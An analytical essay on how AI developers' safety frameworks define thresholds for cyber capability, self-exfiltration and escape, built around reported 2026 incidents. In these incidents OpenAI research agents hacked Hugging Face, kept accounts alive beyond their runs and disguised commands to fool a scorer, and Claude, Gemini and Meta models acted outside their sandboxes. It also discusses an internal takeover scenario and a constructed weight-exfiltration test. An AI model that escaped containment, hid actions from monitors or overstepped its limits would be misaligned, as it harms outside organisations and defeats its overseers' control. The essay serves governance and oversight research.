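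The agents did a few of the things that autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) requires. They gained access with credentials that other people had left exposed, set up accounts that outlasted their runs, and used another organisation's cloud application as a base. But the models kept running on OpenAI's servers, at OpenAI's expense, and the company could turn them off, though doing so took some time. OpenAI had reported that everything using this family of research models was shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

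Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, is more worried about what agents might do inside the company. She thinks that within six months, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a covert deployment that persists on their developer's machines. She thinks this could grow into a takeover as the company hands more of its work to AI. This scenario resembles the last of Anthropic's six pathways and wouldn't require exfiltrating any weights.

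Her forecast goes well beyond what the July agents did. They were trying to fool an automated scorer and, as Cotra acknowledges, weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Agents disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated, all on a small scale. Still, OpenAI took eleven days to discover the breakout, even though the agents were making little effort to hide from people.

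### Was the attack Critical?

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that several safety advocates thought the attack met this standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought it had on a "plain reading", since the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.

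Johnson also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The phrase "of all severity levels" could mean that a model must demonstrate the most severe kind of exploit, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. It was unclear whether the agents had found one, and OpenAI's later report only partly resolves this. Agents did gain full control of a Hugging Face machine, but when they took deep control of a machine at OpenAI, they used a flaw that was already public. The words "many" and "critical" also make it harder to argue that the threshold was crossed, because the attack centred on one company, and a site that hosts AI models isn't obviously a critical system.

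These objections apply only to the first route. The critics seem to have the better argument on the second, which has no requirement about severity or the number of targets. OpenAI wrote in August that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI could reply that the attack wasn't novel, or that Hugging Face was less hardened than it looked because people had left credentials exposed online. It could also point out that nobody gave the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, but this would be a strange reason for a lower rating, because an agent that chooses its own target has had less guidance than the threshold allows.

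The threshold is also hard to apply because it describes what a model can do, whereas hundreds of agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. A test that gives one agent one task might therefore underrate the model. It would make little sense to discount what a model did with help from its own copies, since anyone who can run one copy can usually run more.

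OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review. OpenAI's August summary gives no verdict either, but two of its other posts give a partial answer. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical. OpenAI therefore hadn't designated the research model Critical, but it didn't explain in either post whether it had assessed that model and found it below Critical or had never assessed it.

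A Critical verdict would have made little practical difference for the research model itself, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on 25 July. It would have mattered more for the company's other work, because OpenAI would have had to specify Critical-level safeguards immediately and decide whether the halt covered other models of similar ability.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The attack also reopened a dispute from February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

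Under the framework, a High rating calls for safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law by deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model hadn't shown. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

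There is something to be said for both readings:

- **High is enough.** The framework's list of safeguards for a High model includes protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear elsewhere, where OpenAI explains what harm such a model might do.
- **High and autonomous.** The explanation shows what the safeguards are for. A model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to get far in evading its overseers. The framework's entry on Long-range Autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with that ability is High in a Tracked Category, which would be largely redundant if a High rating were enough.

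The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because a condition that removes a safeguard should appear next to that safeguard. OpenAI's reading is defensible, but the company clarified the rule in the same document where it relied on the clarification. Its reading also depends on judging that a model lacks long-range autonomy, and the framework sets no threshold for long-range autonomy.

After July, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that its models lacked autonomy. The attack went on for days without human direction, and Johnson asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could say that no single agent ran for the whole attack, since some stopped and others continued their work. But under the framework, models need only enough autonomy to carry out something like a cyberattack, which these agents did.

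OpenAI may have more room to dispute the word "deployment". The framework requires these safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and only a small number of employees used the research model. But Wijk and colleagues report that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, which is large by ordinary standards, if a test counts as deployment. OpenAI monitored most internal use of coding agents and many training runs, but not the tests. If tests don't count as deployment, the rule didn't cover the setting where the models had the fewest safeguards.

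### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra in two stages. In its 7 August post, it said it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity, but it did not yet designate it Critical. It strengthened protection of the model's weights, restricted network access, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

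OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being certain that it met the threshold. If it had treated Astra as Critical on the same basis, the halt on development would have begun on 7 August. Instead, it let some work continue under stricter controls. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, although OpenAI's own post that day referred only to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

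On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it. The evidence came from benchmarks and from the expert-supervised tests in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system. In a benchmark built from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI doesn't specify by which of the two routes Astra reached Critical. Its plain-language summary describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. This matches the first route but leaves out "of all severity levels", the phrase Johnson picked out. The post also describes only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. If those two targets and the benchmarks were enough to count as "many", it is harder to argue that the July attack involved too few systems. Astra's results are better evidence than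 the July attack in another respect, because experts chose the targets and watched the model work.

The designation had less effect than the framework's wording suggests. OpenAI had restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before the designation, and announced alongside it that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would initially get access for advanced cybersecurity work. The dates fit both a generous interpretation, that OpenAI slowed down on suspicion alone and had its safeguards ready by the time it was sure, and a less generous one, that it declared the threshold reached only when doing so no longer required it to stop.

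Critical is a rating for hacking ability. OpenAI did not find that Astra could take its own weights or keep itself running elsewhere, though hacking skills would help with both. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but the agents that gained administrator control of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, in a separate test, were running on a model from the same family as Astra with different post-training.

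### What OpenAI paused, and why

All the pauses in the table began before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The hacking benchmark, and frontier models in research clusters if they could run code or use tools that reach the internet | The attack |
| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and models derived from it | The attack |
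| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements | Astra's test results |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | The attack and Astra's results |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and Astra's results |

Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards. In September, however, OpenAI said it had used the two-week pause after the attack to harden its training infrastructure.

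These accounts are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether OpenAI would have paused training more widely because of the attack if Astra had scored lower. If not, OpenAI might stop only the model and the test involved after a future breakout by a model well below Critical.

### Breakouts at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards in an outside evaluator's environment, where a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic notes that the models did not need to hack their way out. On 4 August, AISI also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test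 in which AISI had deliberately given it access.

The first three cases are sandbox escapes in a weak sense, since the models acted outside the environment meant to confine them but didn't have to break through anything. In the AISI case, Mythos 5 was allowed online and exceeded its other limits, so that case isn't a sandbox escape. All four are better evidence of propensity than of the ability to escape. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic added that the evaluation setup had probably contributed, because Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did.

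Anthropic paused third-party cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also searched recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, although models had used various misconfigurations. It was planning an independent review with METR.

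Anthropic does not say in its account of these incidents whether they crossed a threshold. The higher estimate of misalignment risk in its August Risk Report covers overall risk. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems hardly fits models that are only being tested.

Less is known about the Gemini breakouts that the Wall Street Journal reported in September. Google gave a verdict on Gemini 4 Argon's capabilities in October, but it is unclear whether the company reached one on the models that escaped.

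Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had accessed the internet and hacked an outside system. The cause was a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). It is unclear whether Meta then assessed the model against its framework. The framework has no threshold for containment, so Meta might have had no level to declare even after a thorough investigation.

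## Where does the wording leave room for interpretation, and what would narrow it?

The same test results can count as crossing a threshold under one company's framework but not another's. Applying the current Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks to a single case shows which words cause the difference.

### A constructed case

This case is invented, and no developer has reported these results. A company switches off a new model's safeguards to test its full ability, and finds the following:

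- In 20 runs of ordinary coding work, the model leaves its sandbox in 6, although nobody asked it to.
- Testers set it five steps towards replication, one at a time: obtaining a set of weights, earning money, renting a server, installing a copy there and keeping the copy running. It succeeds at each step 60% of the time.
- When it has to complete all five steps in a single run, it fails in all 10 runs.
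- When testers ask it to copy its own weights out of a mock-up of the company's security, it succeeds in 1 of 10 runs.

The company has used the model only in tests so far, but it plans to let its researchers use the model to help build a successor. It could truthfully announce that the model never replicated, even though the model had got its weights past a copy of the company's defences.

### What the numbers can support

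If the five steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. A model that can replicate at that rate would still fail ten full runs in a row about 45% of the time, and testers would need nearly 40 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it replicate once.

The ten failures are still some evidence that the steps don't strongly tend to succeed or fail together. If they did, the model would complete the chain much more often than 8% of the time. In the extreme case, it would do so in 60% of runs, and the chance of ten straight failures would be about 1 in 10,000.

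One success in ten tries at copying out the weights is even weaker evidence of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from under 1% to about 45%. For the sandbox breakouts, it runs from about 12% to 54%. The breakouts are the firmest finding because even the low end of that range means the model leaves in about one run in eight.

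A low success rate is not very reassuring if the model can try again, because one successful self-exfiltration may be enough. At a true rate of 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, provided nobody stops the model after an early failure.

### Three frameworks, different verdicts

| Framework | Closest threshold | Verdict | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Not met during testing; undecided once researchers rely on the model | "highly relied on", "moderate capacity", "plausible" |
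| OpenAI, version 2 | Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a Research Category | Not met | "and", "without also utilizing" |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Cybersecurity, High and Critical | Undecided | "reasonably hardened", "hardened", "novel" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness | Met, on a plain reading | "cannot rule out" |

Under Anthropic's policy, the model doesn't meet the threshold while it is only being tested, because nobody relies on it until researchers start using it to build its successor. The six breakouts suggest that it can act on its own, but they show "subterfuge" only if it tried to hide what it was doing. Its success at copying out the weights makes self-exfiltration plausible, but the threshold requires that the model could plausibly commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. People who disagree about what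 an escaped copy would do will also disagree about whether the model meets that requirement.

Readers would at least learn whether Anthropic believes its models have crossed the relevant thresholds, because Anthropic promises to discuss this in its Risk Reports. The breakouts would weaken any argument in those reports that the model has no tendency towards sabotage.

OpenAI's definition of ARA is the easiest to apply, because nothing in the results shows the model committing crimes that add up to severe harm. The cybersecurity thresholds are harder. A model can reach High by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and Critical by carrying out novel attacks on "hardened" ones given only a high-level goal. "Copy your weights out" is a high-level goal. OpenAI could hardly deny that a mock-up closely resembling its real security was reasonably hardened, and a critic could fairly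 call it hardened. The difference matters because only Critical requires OpenAI to halt development.

In practice, OpenAI would probably treat the model as High, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal decision. The loss-of-control tiers in its separate Frontier Governance Framework add little here, because Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection "reliably", and the results don't show that.

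The model reaches Google DeepMind's level more clearly than the others, because that level depends on what the company can rule out. After these results, it could hardly rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards. The company might object that a sandbox is a barrier and not a form of oversight, so a model that breaks out in full view hasn't shown stealth, but that wouldn't be enough to rule out the risk. Google DeepMind would then have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before letting researchers use the model to automate AI research. Given the six breakouts, it couldn't easily justify that judgment by arguing that the model was "very unlikely" to have dangerous propensities.

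The breakouts are the best-supported finding, but they would not by themselves cross a threshold at any of the three companies. OpenAI's discarded 2023 wording, "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", would have fitted the weights test much better. People could still have argued about whether the mock-up was faithful and whether one success was enough, but those are questions about evidence rather than wording.

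### Where the vagueness comes from

Some of the ambiguity comes from words of degree. Anthropic's "moderate capacity" could include a model that passes each step 60% of the time, or exclude one that completes the whole chain 8% of the time. "Can" has the same problem because it specifies no success rate, even though it sounds like a yes-or-no matter. Two evaluators who agree about every run in the constructed case could still disagree about whether the model "can" take its weights.

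Security conditions also leave room for interpretation, since a model's ability to escape depends on the defences around it. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that its security levels adopt RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures. Two companies could therefore claim the same level with quite different defences, and the same model might be able to exfiltrate its weights from one company but not the other. In another footnote, Google DeepMind acknowledges that RAND's framework was not specifically designed for models that reach the company's AI research levels.

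Conjunctions and exclusions can also decide whether a model meets a definition. OpenAI's definition of ARA joins its items with "and", so a model that lacks just one of them doesn't qualify. The definition also excludes tracked capabilities, so if the model in the constructed case got its weights out by hacking, OpenAI might not count that success towards ARA.

The burden of proof determines what a company may conclude when a model fails to replicate in a test. If the company needs positive evidence that the model can replicate, ten failed attempts leave it without that evidence. If it has to rule the ability out, as under Google DeepMind's stealth level, ten failed attempts are far too few. It would need about 300 in a row to be 95% confident that the model's true success rate was below 1%, and the framework doesn't specify what claim the company must be confident in, or how confident it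 must be.

These ambiguities would matter less if someone independent resolved them. Anthropic assigns "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who also carries out the policy. The person who decides what "moderate" means, however conscientious, therefore also has to keep the company's work moving.

### What the critics say

The most systematic academic criticism of this kind concerns OpenAI. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for the people who use it. The paper sorts each provision of the policy by how strongly it pushes a particular person towards or away from an action. A provision may demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse the action, and only a demand or a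 refusal leaves the person no choice.

On this scale, the framework requests some evaluations but demands none. Coggins and colleagues compared its three Tracked Categories with a catalogue of 24 types of AI risk and found that the framework gave low priority to evaluating 21 of them. It requests only some research on AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and merely allows evaluation of risks from several AI systems interacting. That last gap proved real about ten months after the paper appeared, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

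The paper also finds that the framework allows the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it. This is a fair reading, though the board can reverse such decisions. In the constructed case, OpenAI's leadership could conclude on its own that the mock-up wasn't "hardened" and continue development without breaking any rule.

Some of the paper's other conclusions are less convincing. It argues that the framework can't demand anything, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every voluntary policy and doesn't help distinguish a tightly worded framework from a loose one. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings on the grounds that they played no part in its operations. The paper concludes from this that the company "encourages" the deployment of models with medium capabilities, but "allows" would be a better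 description.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearly better than the old one, especially on misalignment in models used inside the company, but criticizes the sections on safeguards for mostly not saying how much assurance OpenAI needs. OpenAI says it sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, a level of performance the safeguard has to reach, but the framework gives no figures for these thresholds. Readers therefore can't tell whether a monitor that misses one escape attempt in ten would pass.

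The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but similarly finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

### The developers' defence

The companies' main reply is that precise rules go out of date or miss new dangers. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. It had to replace the tasks named in its first policy, and it found that testing every three months pushed its teams to put the frequency of evaluations ahead of their quality. It also dropped its sixfold buffer, partly because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine exactly how large a buffer should be.

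Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate what safeguards models beyond the current frontier will need, so it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches a given capability level. This seems sensible, since a safeguard chosen two years early might protect against the wrong thing.

These are good reasons to let tests and safeguards change, but not to leave the thresholds undefined. A benchmark may be obsolete within a year, but a definition of "basic oversight" or of the success rate that counts as "can" should last much longer. A company can also replace a test and keep the protection of choosing tests in advance. It could announce the new test before using it, and run both versions on the same model before retiring the old one.

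Critics tend to underestimate the harm a badly chosen numerical threshold can do. A company that has to halt development over a false alarm will trust its next test less, and may set the next threshold at a score no model is likely to reach. A precise threshold is also useful only if it measures something close to the danger, which xAI's limit on dishonesty did not.

Anthropic seems to accept part of the criticism. It hopes its recommendations to the industry will become "increasingly specific over time", and says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. The same idea would suit self-exfiltration, where a model getting through a single layer of security could trigger a modest response.

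### Preset scores

The most obvious way to make words of degree precise is to set a score in advance. For self-exfiltration, a simple rule could be that a model reaches the threshold if it gets its weights out even once. How strict that rule is depends almost entirely on the number of runs. The table gives the chance of at least one success, assuming independent runs.

| True success rate | 10 runs | 50 runs | 300 runs |
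|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With ten runs, a company would probably miss a model that succeeds 5% of the time. More runs needn't be very expensive. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Paying staff to build and supervise the tests would add to this, but the total would still be small for a company that trains frontier models.

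A model may recognise a test or deliberately do badly on it. Developers could allow for this by letting a high score trigger the response but not letting a low score clear the model. The company could still declare the threshold reached for other reasons, which answers much of the objection that fixed tests miss new risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes the opposite approach, saying that some evaluations can help rule out an ability but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has it. That is true of easy proxy tasks, but much less so of a test in which the model takes its own weights out of a faithful replica of the company's security.

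OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity is an attempt at an industry-wide score. According to Anews, it builds on an essay in which Pachocki urged developers to agree on common measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. A shared number would make it harder for each company to interpret a threshold in its own favour, and careful developers would have less to lose by slowing down if their rivals had to do the same.

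Perplexity is a doubtful measure for escape, however. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains matter because agents need to plan and recover from mistakes to get out of a sandbox. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The model in the constructed case could improve considerably at escaping without much change in its perplexity.

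### Stated test conditions

A score means little unless readers know how the company obtained it. METR lists thorough elicitation among the common elements of safety policies, but describes it as an intention to avoid underestimating a model. A threshold could instead state the minimum conditions of a fair test. For self-exfiltration, one version might read as follows:

> The model copies a file the size of its own weights out of a replica of the company's current security in at least one of 50 runs, with its safeguards off and up to a week for each run.

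This is only an illustration, and 50 might well be the wrong number. But it replaces "can" with a rate, specifies the security the model must defeat and includes no condition about crime or catastrophe. It also shows why the result in the constructed case is hard to interpret. The company would have run only 10 of the required 50 tests, but its single success would already have been enough to decide whether the threshold was met, provided the mock-up was faithful and the file was large enough.

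The wording would have some disadvantages. As with OpenAI's 2023 wording, a company could bring a model back below the threshold by improving its defences, though for this danger that is largely desirable. A faithful replica would be expensive to build and would need strong protection, because a thief could practise on it. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed its real defences substantially, or the result would soon be out of date.

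Readers would need to know that the replica matched the real system, but an outside inspector could confirm this without publishing the details of the company's security.

### Rules for real incidents

Better test conditions would not help when a model breaks out during work that isn't a test of escape. The six runs in the constructed case were ordinary coding work, with no plan to measure anything about sandboxes. Under the current frameworks, a company can investigate such a breakout thoroughly without ever saying what it means for a threshold. OpenAI did much the same after the Hugging Face attack. It published a technical report but gave no reasoned verdict on whether the research model was Critical.

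Google DeepMind says it tries to learn from incidents by monitoring released models, and may update its risk assessments as a result. It also promises to review its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Both are useful, but the monitoring covers models that are already released, and the company decides what counts as reasonable grounds.

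A sharper rule would require the company to give a written verdict, within a fixed time, after every breakout the model was not asked to attempt. To assess ability, the company would have to determine whether the model defeated a working defence or used a gap that somebody had left. To assess propensity, it would have to determine what the model was trying to do and whether it continued after signs that it had gone too far. The company could still conclude that no threshold had been crossed, but it would have to give its reasons, and readers could compare them with those it gives after later breakouts.

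The rule would need a lower limit on what companies must report immediately. A model that leaves its sandbox in 30% of runs might do so hundreds of times a week, and reporting each event separately would make the serious cases hard to find. A company could instead group similar events from one model and immediately report only those that reached another organisation's systems or the machines that hold the weights. A harder problem is that the rule might discourage companies from looking for breakouts. It would work best alongside a duty to monitor, as OpenAI now does for training and evaluations that involve tools. The rewrite of OpenAI's framework that Axios reported in August would be a good place for such a rule.

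### Outside judges

Companies could adopt all these changes and still decide for themselves whether the replica was faithful or the breakout was serious. Coggins and colleagues conclude that reducing AI risks effectively will require stronger governance than industry self-regulation. Anthropic also thinks the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably to let third parties judge developers' safety arguments.

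Anthropic's policy already describes how an outside review would work. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see the report with only the redactions the law requires. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims. It calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations do this kind of work.

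This is a good design, but it would apply automatically to very few cases. A review is automatically required only for models that cross the automated research threshold. The model in the constructed case has taken its weights out of a mock-up and broken out of its sandbox repeatedly, but neither result would guarantee a review. Extending the automatic requirement to serious evidence of self-exfiltration would be a small change.

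OpenAI's proposal for common industry limits leaves open how to enforce them and what role governments might play. Without an enforcer, each company would presumably report its own score.

Having outside reviewers apply a vague threshold doesn't make it precise. They wouldn't have a product release depending on the answer, but they might disagree about "moderate capacity" as easily as employees would. Their published decisions could gradually settle what the words mean, as court rulings do for a statute, but that would take many cases, and self-exfiltration should be kept rare.

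Developers could get some of the same benefit sooner by publishing their verdicts on invented test results. Each company would take a few sets of results, such as the one above, and say whether they met its threshold, which words in the threshold decided the matter, and what it would do next. This would take little effort and reveal nothing about the company's security. The company could still change its tests, but it would be harder to choose a convenient reading of "hardened" after a real model escapes.
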